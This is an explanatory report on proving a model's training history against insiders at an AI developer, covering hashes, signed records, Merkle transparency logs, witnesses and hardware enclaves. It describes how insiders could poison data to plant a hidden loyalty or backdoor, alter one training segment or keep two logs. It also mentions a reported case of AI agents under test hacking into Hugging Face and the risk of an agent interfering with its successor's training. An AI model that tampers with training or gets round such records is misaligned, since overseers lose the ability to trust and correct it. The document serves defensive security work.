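# Attesting a model's training history against insiders within an AI developer

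## The claim to be proved, who checks it and who could falsify it

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large file of numbers that a company produces through a long automated process called training. Nobody can tell by looking at the file which process produced it. Attesting a model's training history means giving someone good evidence that a particular model came from a particular declared process. The evidence might be for a board about to approve a release, a safety team whose test results mean little if a colleague swapped the model afterwards, or an outside auditor.

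A model's training history is hardest to prove when the threat is inside the company, because the people best placed to tamper with the model have valid passwords and badges, work on machines the company owns or rents, and often have the same employer as the person doing the checking. Researchers and engineers have proposed four kinds of evidence: signed records of each step, training inside parts of a processor that the machine's administrators cannot access, repeating some of the computation, and cryptographic proofs that the computation followed the stated procedure.

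### Training runs and checkpoints

The numbers in the file are the model's weights. Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them in a great many small steps. At each step the software draws a batch of examples from the training data and measures how badly the current weights predict them (the loss). It then works out, for every weight, which direction of change would reduce the loss, and moves the weight a little that way. In symbols, step *t* is

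(w₍t+1₎, o₍t+1₎) = U(w₍t₎, o₍t₎, b₍t₎, s)

where *w* stands for the weights, *o* for some running averages that the update rule carries from one step to the next, *b* for the batch, and *s* for the settings, including the seed that fixes any random choices. A training run is *U* applied over and over. In principle, then, anyone who has everything on the right-hand side can recompute the left. In practice the same calculation can round differently from one execution to the next. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on hidden tampering with AI models, point out that auditors who cannot reproduce a run may struggle to rule out foul play.

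Training runs have two broad phases. Pre-training uses enormous collections of text and gives the model its general abilities. Post-training uses much smaller, selected material and feedback to shape how the model behaves, including which requests it refuses and whose instructions it follows. The declared run is the data, code, settings and starting weights that the firm says produced the model across both phases.

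A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training, or the finished weights. Developers already save checkpoints so that they can restart a run after a machine fails. For auditing, Banerjee and Aarne would like a snapshot at every step, with the weights before and after, the batch, the seeds and the loss, though they concede that this would probably create major storage bottlenecks. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, and the developer stores each weight and its two running averages at four bytes apiece. One snapshot then takes about 12 terabytes. Saving one at each of a hundred thousand steps would take about 1.2 exabytes, while a thousand snapshots spread over the run would take about 12 petabytes, which a large developer could plausibly afford. A practical record therefore has gaps, and the stretch of training between two recorded checkpoints is called a segment.

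### Hashes, signatures and commitments

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing one bit of a multi-terabyte checkpoint gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to construct two different files with the same hash. An auditor who has the 64 characters can therefore check that a file is identical to the one a colleague hashed last month. For a dataset of many files, the firm hashes each file and then hashes the list of hashes, which gives one value for the whole dataset.

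Hashes can't be used to measure how similar two files are, which causes problems later. Two checkpoints that differ by a rounding error in one weight have hashes as different as those of two unrelated files.

A digital signature ties a hash to a private key, a secret number that the signer keeps. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that someone holding the private key signed exactly this content. Here, a signed statement is a signed record of which inputs and steps produced which output; some software tools call it an "attestation". A valid signature does not show that the record is true or that the person using the key was its rightful holder.

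A commitment is a hash that the firm publishes or deposits in advance. If the firm deposits the hash of its training data before the run begins, it cannot later substitute a cleaner dataset unnoticed. The hash of a large, unpredictable file reveals practically nothing about its contents. For something short and guessable, such as a settings file, the firm should add a random string before hashing, or a reader could try likely versions until one matched. The firm should also deposit the hash somewhere that potential tamperers do not control, because anyone who administers the database could replace the hash.

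### Four links

The firm wants to say that the model in service came from the declared run. That sentence contains four separate claims, and each can fail while the others hold:

1. Inputs: the machines used the data, code, settings and starting weights that the firm declared.
2. Procedure: the machines ran the declared procedure on those inputs, with no steps missing and none added.
3. Output: that computation produced this checkpoint.
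4. Service: this checkpoint is the one now answering users.

An insider breaks the input link by replacing a data file after the firm has committed to it and before the machines load it. An insider breaks the procedure link by running extra training on undeclared material. The output link fails if the computation is faithful but someone replaces the resulting file before anyone takes the hash. The service link fails if the servers load a different version while the approved checkpoint is still in storage with its hash intact.

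Hashes are more useful for checking claims about inputs and service than claims about procedure and output. Inputs and service can largely be checked by comparing a file's hash with a reference value, which is easy if a trustworthy machine does the comparison. Procedure and output concern a computation that may last weeks across thousands of chips, and a file's hash cannot show how the file was produced. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly checking served models against reference hashes, but they call the equivalent check during training significantly harder because the weights change so often that there is no stable hash to compare with.

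### Coming from the declared run and being untampered

People slide easily from "it came from the declared run" to "nobody secretly altered it". Neither claim implies the other.

A member of the data team could plant harmful examples in the dataset a month before the firm commits to it. This poisoning could give the model a secret loyalty, a hidden tendency to serve a particular person or body. If the firm then trains on exactly the data it committed to and serves exactly the resulting checkpoint, all four links hold even though someone has secretly altered the model.

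Suppose a machine fails halfway through a run. The engineers restart with a gentler setting, their manager agrees, and nobody updates the declaration. The model did not come from the declared run, yet no one did anything secret or forbidden. Such cases are probably much more common than sabotage, and staff will soon lose patience with a verifier who treats every mismatch as sabotage.

Banerjee and Aarne define the integrity of an AI system as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications". Whether a modification is secret or unauthorized depends on who knew about it and who had the right to decide on it. Evidence about a computation can support a claim about where a model came from, but the claim that nobody tampered with the model also needs a review of the declared inputs and a trustworthy account of who approved each change.

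### The insiders

An insider is any person, from a data-centre technician to the chief executive, or any AI agent with legitimate access to the firm's systems. For attestation, the important difference between insiders is which parts of those systems each can access or change.

| Insider | What they can touch | Links they can break |
|---|---|---|
| Data staff | Training examples, the filters that remove bad ones, material from contractors | Inputs |
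| Training engineers | Code, settings, running jobs, checkpoints in use | Inputs, procedure, output |
| Infrastructure administrators | Accounts, storage, scheduling software, logs | All four |
| Data-centre technicians | Processors, drives, cables | All four, at the machines they can reach |
| Holders of signing keys | Signed statements | None directly, but they can sign a false account of any |
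| Executives | Other people's permissions, exceptions, budgets, jobs | All four, through others |
| AI agents | Whatever their accounts allow, often as much as an engineer's | Those of the staff they work for |

Data staff have a further option that the table understates: if they act before the declaration, they need not break any link at all.

Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as a moderately likely source of attacks on a model's integrity, below foreign states, but note that the two overlap when an intelligence service recruits an employee. They worry about both senior and junior staff. Executives can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. Junior engineers work directly with the data and the weights, and attract much less attention than executives. The law deters insiders unevenly. In the United States, the Economic Espionage Act clearly applies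 if a foreign government is involved. Otherwise prosecutors would probably turn to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and, as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has tested it against an employee who subverts a model through access the firm gave them.

They worry that an AI agent could interfere with the training of its successor, though they thought the models of the time probably lacked the ability. That judgement is less reassuring now. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents under test hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to a Reuters report that NDTV carried that November. The target was another firm's systems and not a training run, but agents that can break into a company from outside should not be assumed harmless inside one.

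The Reuters report also cites former staff and others familiar with OpenAI's practices, who said that the company kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could see the details of many unrelated projects. They said that employees often modified internal testing tools and that the changes were not always checked for security problems. OpenAI answered that it holds much of its most sensitive work separately under strict controls, that the shared repository does not contain the model weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. Most of these complaints concern read access, but tampering requires write access, which firms normally grant to fewer people.

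### What is known to have happened

The best-documented recent insider case at a leading developer is an allegation of eavesdropping. The US Department of Justice, in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), announced the arrest on 9 October 2026 of an engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025. According to the complaint, OpenAI staff found a recorder on about 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The complaint also says that the company concluded he had installed it about two days earlier, and that he was not authorized to attend meetings in that room.

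Prosecutors charged the former OpenAI engineer with intercepting oral communications. The indictment of 27 October covered only that offence, not theft of trade secrets or economic espionage (Tom's Hardware, *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings*). In a filing of 23 November, prosecutors described dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from throughout September (The Straits Times, *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*). If they are right, the eavesdropping went on for weeks before anyone noticed. He has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. On 24 November a judge granted him bail, remarking "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now", and prosecutors had said they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage (The Times of Israel, *US judge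 orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*). The court set the trial for 20 January.

The allegations do not include tampering with a model. *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (L.A. Times, 2026) quotes a post in which OpenAI said it had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. This is the company's own account, given early in the investigation. If the charge is true, the case shows that someone working against a firm can pass its screening and hold a badge.

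ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 and then sued him in Beijing for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, alleging a deliberate attack on the infrastructure it uses to train language models, according to *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (The Star, 2024). ByteDance said that he tampered with code in an internal training project during June and July because he resented how the firm allocated resources, and that official projects were unaffected (TechNode, 2024). Fortune (2024) described social media posts claiming that he altered parameters across a group of processors and caused up to $10 million in damage. ByteDance accused him of sabotaging a colleague's project, and nobody has alleged that he planted hidden behaviour in a model the public used.

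News searches turned up no ruling in that lawsuit and no confirmed case of an employee secretly altering a model's weights. Other known incidents are of a different kind. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing confidential AI information. The one real attack on a model's integrity that Banerjee and Aarne describe came from an outside security researcher, who planted text in public code repositories on which the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 trained. It is debatable how reassuring the lack of confirmed cases is, because a firm that found such an alteration might well keep quiet about it, and a firm without good training records might never find it.

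### The verifiers

The verifier is whoever must be convinced. Titles and powers vary between firms, but four kinds recur:

- A board usually sees reports, summaries and signed statements. It can demand more, though few directors could do much with a checkpoint.
- A safety team can often run the model, read its weights and look through the training data and code. Its access depends on executives, and its members may be colleagues of the insider.
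- Internal audit typically sees approvals, access logs and contracts, and can interview staff. It often reports to the board, and it seldom has machine-learning expertise of its own.
- An outside auditor sees what the contract allows, which could be supervised work with the weights on the firm's premises or only the ability to send the model questions.

Banerjee and Aarne judge that black-box testing, in which an auditor can only question the model, is unlikely to uncover even a basic backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase or context sets off. Such testing is even weaker evidence of a model's origin, because two models with quite different histories can give the same answers to every question an auditor has time to ask. Even a verifier with full access relies on machines that other people run. If an attacker controls the storage system, the file that the auditor hashes may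 differ from the file that the servers load.

### How this differs from convincing a rival

Many of the tools for this problem would also let one company or state show a distrustful rival what it trained. Secrecy is the main constraint there, because the rival must verify the claim without seeing the weights or the data. Within one firm, the verifier is usually allowed to inspect both, so they can check the claim by opening the files or rerunning part of the training job.

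A rival also has to treat the whole developer as potentially dishonest, because every log, machine and employee statement comes from it. In the insider problem, the firm as a whole wants the truth, but some staff do not. Because the firm owns the machines, it can help the verifier by locking rooms, splitting permissions and rewriting the training software so that runs are easier to repeat. Requiring two people to approve a change is a real obstacle to one disgruntled engineer, though it is of little use against a government that can instruct both approvers.

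The insider problem is harder in one respect, because an internal verifier works on the same network as the insider, using a laptop that the infrastructure administrators manage, whereas a foreign inspector brings their own equipment and is based in another country. The advantage of an honest majority also shrinks the more senior the insider is, and if the chief executive is tampering, the case begins to resemble the rival's.

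### One run, one altered segment

One invented example makes the methods easier to compare. A firm records a training run as 1,000 segments of equal computation, 980 of pre-training followed by 20 of post-training. Checkpoint 0 holds the starting weights and checkpoint 1,000 holds the finished model. For each segment, the firm records the hashes of the starting and ending checkpoints, the batches of data, the code version, the settings and the seed.

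One insider secretly alters one segment so that the machines do something the record omits, such as training on a few hundred extra examples. The insider then lets the software save and hash the result as usual.

The hash at the end of the altered segment is thus a correct hash of a tampered checkpoint. The next segment starts from that checkpoint, so a verifier who checks only that each segment begins where the previous one ended will find nothing wrong. The records of the other 999 segments are accurate, including those that continue training the tampered model. The only discrepancy is between the altered segment's recorded inputs and its recorded output.

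An insider who edits a stored checkpoint after the firm has hashed it is easier to catch, because the file no longer matches its hash. Banerjee and Aarne add that random changes to the weights cause a sharp rise in the loss, which stands out against the logged values. But their examples involve damage to the weights, and a short stretch of ordinary training on chosen data need not change the loss much.

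The insider is also likely to favor post-training segments. Post-training data mostly comes from private sources, so poisoning it generally takes inside access, and Banerjee and Aarne suspect that firms vet it less rigorously than the public text they use for pre-training. An alteration made during post-training also has less subsequent training to survive. A verifier with time to examine only a few segments would do well to start with the 20 post-training segments, which are 2% of the computation.

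## Signed records and divided authority

Software companies have always had to guard against dishonest employees. Most of them record who changed what, sign the records so that nobody can secretly edit them, and split permissions so that no single person can release a change to customers. An AI developer could protect a training run the same way.

There is a good case for using signed records and divided authority and nothing more. Each publicly known insider incident at an AI developer centres on one accused person. If every important change needs a second person's approval, a lone insider has to deceive a colleague or recruit one, who may report the approach. Records also resolve mismatches that have nothing to do with sabotage, such as those caused by a restart that nobody wrote down. A developer needs records whatever other methods it uses, because nobody can rerun a training segment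 without a record of its inputs, and a cryptographic proof has to be about particular committed files.

Banerjee and Aarne, who study hidden tampering, consider signed checkpoints, with their origin checked at each stage, the most promising defence against a swap, in which someone replaces the approved model with another version. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* sorts proposed experiments by how good companies' security turns out to be. Its most hopeful scenario, "Plan A", assumes that companies can prevent swaps, which gives the team hunting for poisoned data more to work with.

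Recording has to begin when the training run does. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) contrasts training with ordinary software builds. An engineer who loses a build log can in principle regenerate it by running the build again, but training does not repeat exactly, so the paper treats the record as the only authoritative account of how a checkpoint was produced. That claim is a little too strong if a firm can rerun segments of training closely enough to compare them with the original, but the firm would still need the record to know what to rerun.

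### From raw data to release

The firm starts by hashing everything that will go into the run. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, list what a training record should tie to the resulting checkpoint:

- the data, with versions, hashes and the rules for sampling from it
- the training scripts and configuration, down to the exact version of the code
- the software environment, including libraries and the container image (the packaged set of software in which a job runs)
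- the settings, such as the learning-rate schedule, the batch size and the seeds
- the type of processor and the versions of its drivers
- start and end times, a hash of the training logs, and hashes of the output files

The signed record should cover software libraries, because an insider who replaces one can change the training without touching the firm's own code. It should also cover the sampling rules, because a dataset's hash fixes which examples exist but not how often the run draws them. Someone who cannot add a harmful example might still make the run draw an existing one five hundred times.

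At each stage, software then writes a signed statement that lists the hashes going in and the hashes coming out. For the run of 1,000 segments, the statements might look like this:

| Stage | Hashes going in | Hashes coming out | Second approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Raw sources, filtering code | Finished dataset | Someone outside the data team |
| Declaration | Dataset, code, settings, environment, checkpoint 0 | The declared run | Safety team |
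| Each segment | Previous checkpoint, batches, code, settings, seed | Next checkpoint | Nobody, unless something changes |
| Testing | Checkpoint 1,000, test questions | Test results | Safety team |
| Release | All the statements above | Approval of checkpoint 1,000 | A release manager and someone from outside the training team |

The hashes of one stage's outputs must match the hashes of the next stage's inputs, so the statements form a chain. in-toto, an open framework for such statements, also lets the firm specify in advance who must carry out each step and in what order.

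Finally, a release gate checks the chain and refuses anything incomplete. Tan and colleagues propose a gate that can allow, quarantine or block a model. In their example, a team downloads an unsigned model from a public hub, in a file format that lets code run when the model is loaded. The gate quarantines the model and records what is missing. If a trial run in isolation produces suspicious network traffic, the gate blocks the model. Quarantine would also suit the undeclared restart, because someone can investigate the gap without calling it an attack.

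Ahi, Agrawal and Valizadeh (2026), in *Introducing the LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI) for Trustworthy AI*, built a small prototype that covers the path from finished checkpoint to serving machine. Their software hashes the checkpoint and signs the hash through Sigstore, an open signing service, using a short-lived identity belonging to the automated build system. It then enters the model version, dataset identifier and training time in a transparency log. Before loading the model, the serving machine checks the hash, the signature, the log entry and the firm's policy, and stops if any check fails. Ahi and colleagues call the overhead negligible but give no measurements. Because the identity is short-lived, the firm has no long-lived key that someone could steal, but an administrator of the build system may still be able to make that system sign.

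### The log and its two proofs

An administrator can delete a signed statement from a folder. A transparency log makes deletion detectable by arranging the statements in a Merkle tree, where each hash above the leaves is computed from the hashes below it.

For a log with eight entries, the log software hashes each entry to get h₁ to h₈. It then hashes neighbouring pairs together, so that h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄) and so on. It does the same with those results to get h₁₂₃₄ and h₅₆₇₈, then hashes these two together to get the root, a 32-byte value that depends on every entry.

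An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. Suppose an auditor holds the third entry and the root. The operator sends her h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈. She hashes her entry to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂ to get h₁₂₃₄, and combines that with h₅₆₇₈. If the result equals the root, the entry is in the log, because nobody knows a feasible way to find substitute hashes that would produce the same root. The proof needs one hash per level of the tree. A log with 2²⁰ entries, a little over a million, has 20 levels, so a proof takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Doubling the size of the log adds 32 bytes to the proof.

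A consistency proof shows that nobody has rewritten or removed earlier entries. Suppose the auditor recorded the root, h₁₂₃₄, when the log had four entries, and it now has eight. The operator sends h₅₆₇₈, and she checks that hashing her old root with it gives the new root. If someone has edited the second entry since then, the left half of the new tree no longer hashes to h₁₂₃₄, and the operator cannot find a right half that makes the check pass. The operator has to send a few more hashes when the old length is not a power of two, but for a log of 2²⁰ entries the proof never needs more than 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

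Both proofs are in everyday use on the web, where public logs record the certificates that identify websites. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, published by the IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, defines a single request that returns both proofs.

Inside one firm, the root is useful mainly because its 32 bytes are easy to store where an insider can't tamper with them. The company secretary can print the root in the board minutes, and an audit firm can keep its own copy. Months later, either of them can ask for a consistency proof. The root also saves bandwidth, but that hardly matters here, since an internal auditor could download a million short entries in an afternoon.

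### What to keep of the run itself

Saving the full state at every step would take over an exabyte in the example from the previous section, so the firm has to choose which checkpoints to keep. Storing them is the main expense. The step-by-step records need only 10 gigabytes for 100,000 steps, at 100 kilobytes a step for batch identifiers, seeds and losses. Hashing the saved checkpoints is quick. A processor core can hash one or two gigabytes a second with SHA-256, so 1,000 machines can hash a 12-terabyte checkpoint in about ten seconds if each takes 12 gigabytes.

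*SciCheck* (2026) avoids most of that storage. At the end of each epoch (one full pass through the training data), its software puts all that epoch's checkpoints under a single Merkle root and enters the root in a ledger. The verifier then draws segments to check, and the software keeps only those, so the trainer never stores more than about one epoch's worth. Because the root is in the ledger before the draw, the trainer cannot tailor a checkpoint to the verifier's choice, and an inclusion proof shows that a drawn checkpoint was under that root.

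Large language models may pass through much of their data only once, so a developer would divide training into fixed segments rather than full passes over the data. With 50 checkpoints per segment, the developer stores about 600 terabytes at a time, compared with 12 petabytes for the whole run. However, a verifier who becomes suspicious a year later cannot examine a segment that the developer has deleted. A sensible compromise would be to keep all 21 checkpoints from post-training, when an insider is most likely to strike. These would take up 252 terabytes, and sampling could cover the rest of the run.

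### Write-once storage and second approvals

Banerjee and Aarne want training data kept on write-once storage, which can be read repeatedly but never overwritten. They also want copies in separate locations, regular re-hashing, and a log of every filter or transformation that staff apply to the data.

The main drawback for researchers is that they can no longer fix data in place. Someone who finds 10,000 duplicated documents has to create a new version of the dataset, hash it, get approval and update the declared run, while the old version still takes up space. Storage that prevents deletion can also conflict with legal demands to erase personal data. A firm can reduce these problems by keeping hashes and signed statements permanently but the data itself only for a fixed period, and by exempting exploratory experiments. Write-once storage doesn't stop an administrator from pointing the training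 software at a different drive, so the machines still have to check the data they load against the logged hash.

Banerjee and Aarne also want several people to authorize every release and any changes to datasets and filters. For a release, someone independent should confirm that the deployed model matches the authorized checkpoint, and the log should record the approvers, the tests and the behaviour the firm intended.

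How much review slows people down depends almost entirely on which actions require it. Suppose 50 researchers each launch four experiments a day and a careful review takes ten minutes. Reviewing everything would take 33 hours a day, or four people's full-time work. If the rule covers only declared runs, changes to them and releases, a dozen reviews a week might be enough, which would take two hours. Waiting for a reviewer can cost more than the review itself. If a run on 10,000 chips stops at three in the morning and nobody may restart it alone, the firm pays for idle chips until a colleague wakes up, at perhaps $20,000 an hour if a chip costs $2 an hour. The firm could let a single engineer restart with identical settings, which the log records anyway, and require a second person for anything that differs.

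Requiring approval also works only as well as reviewers check the changes. When researchers deliberately submitted flawed patches to the Linux kernel, the software at the core of most servers, reviewers caught most of the flaws but not all. A few hundred poisoned examples in a dataset are harder to spot than a bug in a short patch. A newer problem is that one engineer may control both the AI agent that writes a change and the agent that approves it, in which case only one person has acted.

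Banerjee and Aarne concede that many of these measures significantly reduce productivity, which discourages companies from adopting them. They also suggest splitting knowledge of the data filters between teams, but this may make the filters worse and concentrate power in the few people who know the whole system.

### Current practice

Many of the methods come from ordinary software development. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of graded requirements for showing where a program came from. Its *Build* specification starts at level 0, which has no requirements. Level 1 requires an account of how the software was built, which mainly helps catch mistakes. At level 2, a hosted build platform generates and signs the account, which guards against tampering after the build. Level 3 hardens the platform to guard against tampering during the build. Version 1.2 of SLSA adds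 levels for source code, which require first a history of changes and then continuously enforced controls. SLSA's maintainers also recommend it to teams writing code for use within their own company, partly to reduce insider risk.

A developer that signs its finished checkpoints reaches roughly level 2. The altered segment in the running example is a level 3 problem because the tampering happens before there is anything to sign.

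AI development seems to be some way behind. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, found that SLSA was beginning to see some use for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). They describe the Open Source Security Foundation's Model Signing project as a crucial building block that covers the authenticity of a model file but needs other tools to trace its history. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* identifies experiment trackers, which researchers use to log their runs, as the main software that supports provenance for trained checkpoints. According to Spoczynski and colleagues, those trackers typically hold unauthenticated metadata. A person with the right account could therefore edit the usual record of where a checkpoint came from.

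Documentation for outsiders is even weaker. *TAIBOM* (2025), which proposes signed, versioned and timestamped dataset records, notes that the model cards developers publish to describe their models include no signatures or integrity checks.

### Three recent systems

For *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a training platform that writes the record itself. A user submits a dataset, a model and settings through a restricted interface. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, hashes everything, and signs an inventory of the inputs and outputs. Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds whether training lasted 13 seconds or 231. These were tiny jobs on a machine with a laptop processor and one consumer graphics card, and hashing takes longer as files grow, so the figure is weak evidence of how long a multi-terabyte checkpoint would take.

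The guarantee depends on forbidding users to run their own code. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that a user who could run arbitrary code during training could falsify the record, and they support only pre-approved TensorFlow workflows for classification and regression. A frontier laboratory could hardly do research under this restriction. It might manage a final declared run, because engineers have largely settled the code by then. However, people intervene in long runs, and each intervention would need an approved procedure.

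Atlas, by Spoczynski and colleagues, comes closer to a developer's real conditions because users can keep their existing training pipelines. A program runs alongside the training job, records inputs, outputs and changes, and sends signed statements to a modified version of Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log. Each statement contains the hash of the statements for its inputs, so a verifier can follow the chain back as far as policy requires. The program uses enclaves to sign the records, partly because Atlas's threat model includes malicious insiders at the company that rents out the machines.

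Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas by fine-tuning two modest-sized language models and measured a training overhead below 8%, mostly from generating the records. They call the results preliminary. If an 8% overhead held for a $100 million run, the records would cost $8 million, a noticeable expense that a board might well approve. They leave coordinating records across many training machines to future work, and a frontier run uses thousands of machines.

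Tan and colleagues have not yet measured how well their proposed gate works. In their short position paper, they plan to test how many steps of known attacks trigger at least one of the gate's rules, how long checks take and how often the gate quarantines harmless files. Their design assumes that the environment running the gate enforces its rules and keeps its logs. That assumption is reasonable against an outsider's malicious download, but an insider may administer the gate.

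### A signer who records something false

Intruders compromised the build platform at SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, so that it inserted malicious code during each build. Customers then received updates with valid signatures.

If the recording software copies the dataset's hash from the settings file, it records what the engineers intended to load. An insider could then feed in extra examples by another path, and the signed record would be false. To prevent this, the software has to hash the bytes as the machines read them.

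One good defense from ordinary security is to take signing away from anyone who benefits from lying. On AIBoMGen, the user cannot alter the record. But the prototype signs everything with a single key pair, so a platform administrator who obtained the private key could forge any record. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest keeping keys in dedicated hardware and changing them regularly. Logging also helps. If the release gate accepts only statements that appear in the log, a forger has to log the forgery, and the rightful key holder may notice a signature they never made.

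A firm can also divide authority over the records. The storage system can log which files the machines read, the job scheduler can log which container image ran, and the training software can log its batches. If three teams administer these systems, an insider has to falsify all three logs consistently. This is probably the best defence without special hardware or recomputation, though few firms are likely to have separated their administrators this cleanly. It fails against an infrastructure chief with access to all three systems. The firm then needs evidence that does not depend on its own administrators, such as records signed by enclaves or checked by a second computation.

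### A step that never enters the record

An insider might try to leave no record, for example by training checkpoint 990 on undeclared material and putting the result back before segment 991 begins. As with any edit to a stored checkpoint, the hash would no longer match the recorded one, and the gate would detect the mismatch. The gate would also catch a skipped test, as long as the firm's policy lists the required steps. A policy that only checks signatures on the statements present would miss the omission.

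This pushes the insider to work inside a recorded segment, where the undeclared step becomes part of a false record and the replies above apply. Counting machine time is of limited help. Suppose the run takes 100 days and 100,000 steps. Each segment then has about 100 steps of a minute and a half each. One extra step lengthens the segment by 1%, which is easy to mistake for the effect of a slow disk, and replacing a batch instead of adding one takes no extra time.

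The firm can at least make recording automatic. AIBoMGen generates a record for every job, and users cannot opt out unless they exploit a flaw in its interface or worker software. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that such flaws could exist and that the prototype does not yet raise alerts about suspicious activity. They also note that commercial services such as Google Colab and Amazon's SageMaker have no native support for tracking where a model came from.

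### An operator who keeps two logs

The consistency proof protects an auditor who compares two states of the same log, but it can't detect an operator who keeps two logs from the beginning. The board's copy might contain an approval of checkpoint 1,000, while the release gate checks another copy in which the approval names a tampered file. Each log only appends entries, so it passes every consistency proof that its own readers request. Atlas does not protect against this, because Spoczynski and colleagues assume that the log's operator is honest.

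Log witnesses are the standard remedy. A witness keeps the last root it signed. When the operator presents a new one, the witness asks for a consistency proof and co-signs only if the proof holds. Readers accept a root only if it carries enough co-signatures. The IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft standard for websites, includes co-signing. Other parties check that a log is operating correctly, add their signatures to the operator's, and may keep a full copy of the log.

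If readers require co-signatures from *k* of *n* witnesses, two conflicting logs each need *k* co-signatures, and any two groups of *k* witnesses share at least 2*k* − *n* members. Honest witnesses never sign both logs, so the operator has to corrupt at least that many. One corrupt witness is enough when readers require two of three, but the operator needs three when they require four of five, and the log can still run with one of the five offline.

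Witnessing suits a secretive developer, because a witness who checks only roots and proofs learns nothing about the data or the model. An audit firm, a university and a rival developer could each act as a witness with a small program and under a kilobyte of traffic per update. The witnesses should not share an employer, and none of them should be the developer itself. A full copy of the log reveals more, so the developer would probably give one only to its auditor.

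With witnesses in place, the board and the release gate receive the same entries, including any false approval an insider has added. Someone still has to read the entries and, ideally, ask the named approvers whether they remember giving those approvals.

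## Training inside attested enclaves

Separate logs do not protect against an infrastructure chief who controls them all. An enclave takes signing out of that person's control. It is a part of a processor, or a whole virtual machine, that the hardware isolates from the machine's administrators. A key inside the chip signs a statement of which code the enclave is running.

Enclaves protect best against staff who have only software access, which covers nearly everyone at an AI developer. An engineer with full control of a server's operating system, an administrator of the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) and an AI agent using an employee's account can all edit files and kill jobs. But unless they find a flaw in the hardware or in the code inside the enclave, they can't copy the chip's key or change the enclave's memory, so they can't alter a training run and still get a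 signed statement that it ran as declared. In the running example, an insider who feeds a few hundred extra examples into one segment would get a statement with the wrong batch hashes and couldn't sign one with the right hashes.

### From start-up to signed checkpoint

Intel's SGX protects a single program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which suits training better because engineers can move their software in largely unchanged. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, set out how hardware attestation works for a program whose code the verifier can inspect. For one training segment, the steps would be:

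1. As the enclave starts, the hardware hashes the code and configuration that go into it. This hash is the measurement, and editing one line of the training code changes it.
2. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that she uses only once. The final report has to contain it, or an insider could answer with a genuine report from last month.
3. The training software hashes the starting checkpoint, the settings and each batch as it reads them into protected memory, and hashes the new checkpoint before writing it out. It combines these into one hash and hands that to the hardware.
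4. The chip signs the measurement, the nonce and the combined hash. A certificate from the chip maker confirms that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the certificate chain, compares the measurement with an approved value, and recomputes the combined hash from the firm's records.

The combined hash can be trusted only if the code that produced it can, because the chip signs whatever short string the software supplies without checking that it came from the training batches. By reading the code, a verifier can confirm that it hashes the batches after they reach protected memory, so the record covers the bytes that the machines used.

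Jin, Duan and colleagues attacked their own system by changing a line of the program, a random byte of the signed report, or the output that the report covered. Verification failed in all 10 trials of the first attack and all 100 trials of each of the others. On Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, producing a report took about a tenth of a second and checking it took 5 milliseconds, so reports for all 1,000 segments would add less than two minutes to the run.

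The measurement describes the enclave at start-up, so it can miss anything the program loads later. Jin, Duan and colleagues warn that an unmeasured component loaded after start-up might run commands inside the enclave, and suggest admitting only material that cannot execute. Training software routinely loads material that can, including plug-ins, configuration scripts and, in some file formats, checkpoints that run code when opened. The enclave would have to reject all of these or hash them into the signed message before running them.

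### Extending the enclave to the GPU

Processor enclaves alone are far too slow for training large models. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision model entirely inside one, which took 211 seconds, compared with 7 seconds for ordinary training on a GPU. They estimate that enclaves take 1.5 to 2 times as long as unprotected processors for comparable work, so most of the thirtyfold gap comes from not using a GPU.

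GPU confidential computing extends the protected area to include the GPU. In Nvidia's version, the GPU has its own hardware key, checks its firmware at start-up and produces an attestation report. Software in a protected virtual machine on the CPU checks that report before sending any work, and the CPU and GPU then encrypt the data they exchange. An administrator of the host machine sees only encrypted data, and any change to it makes decryption fail.

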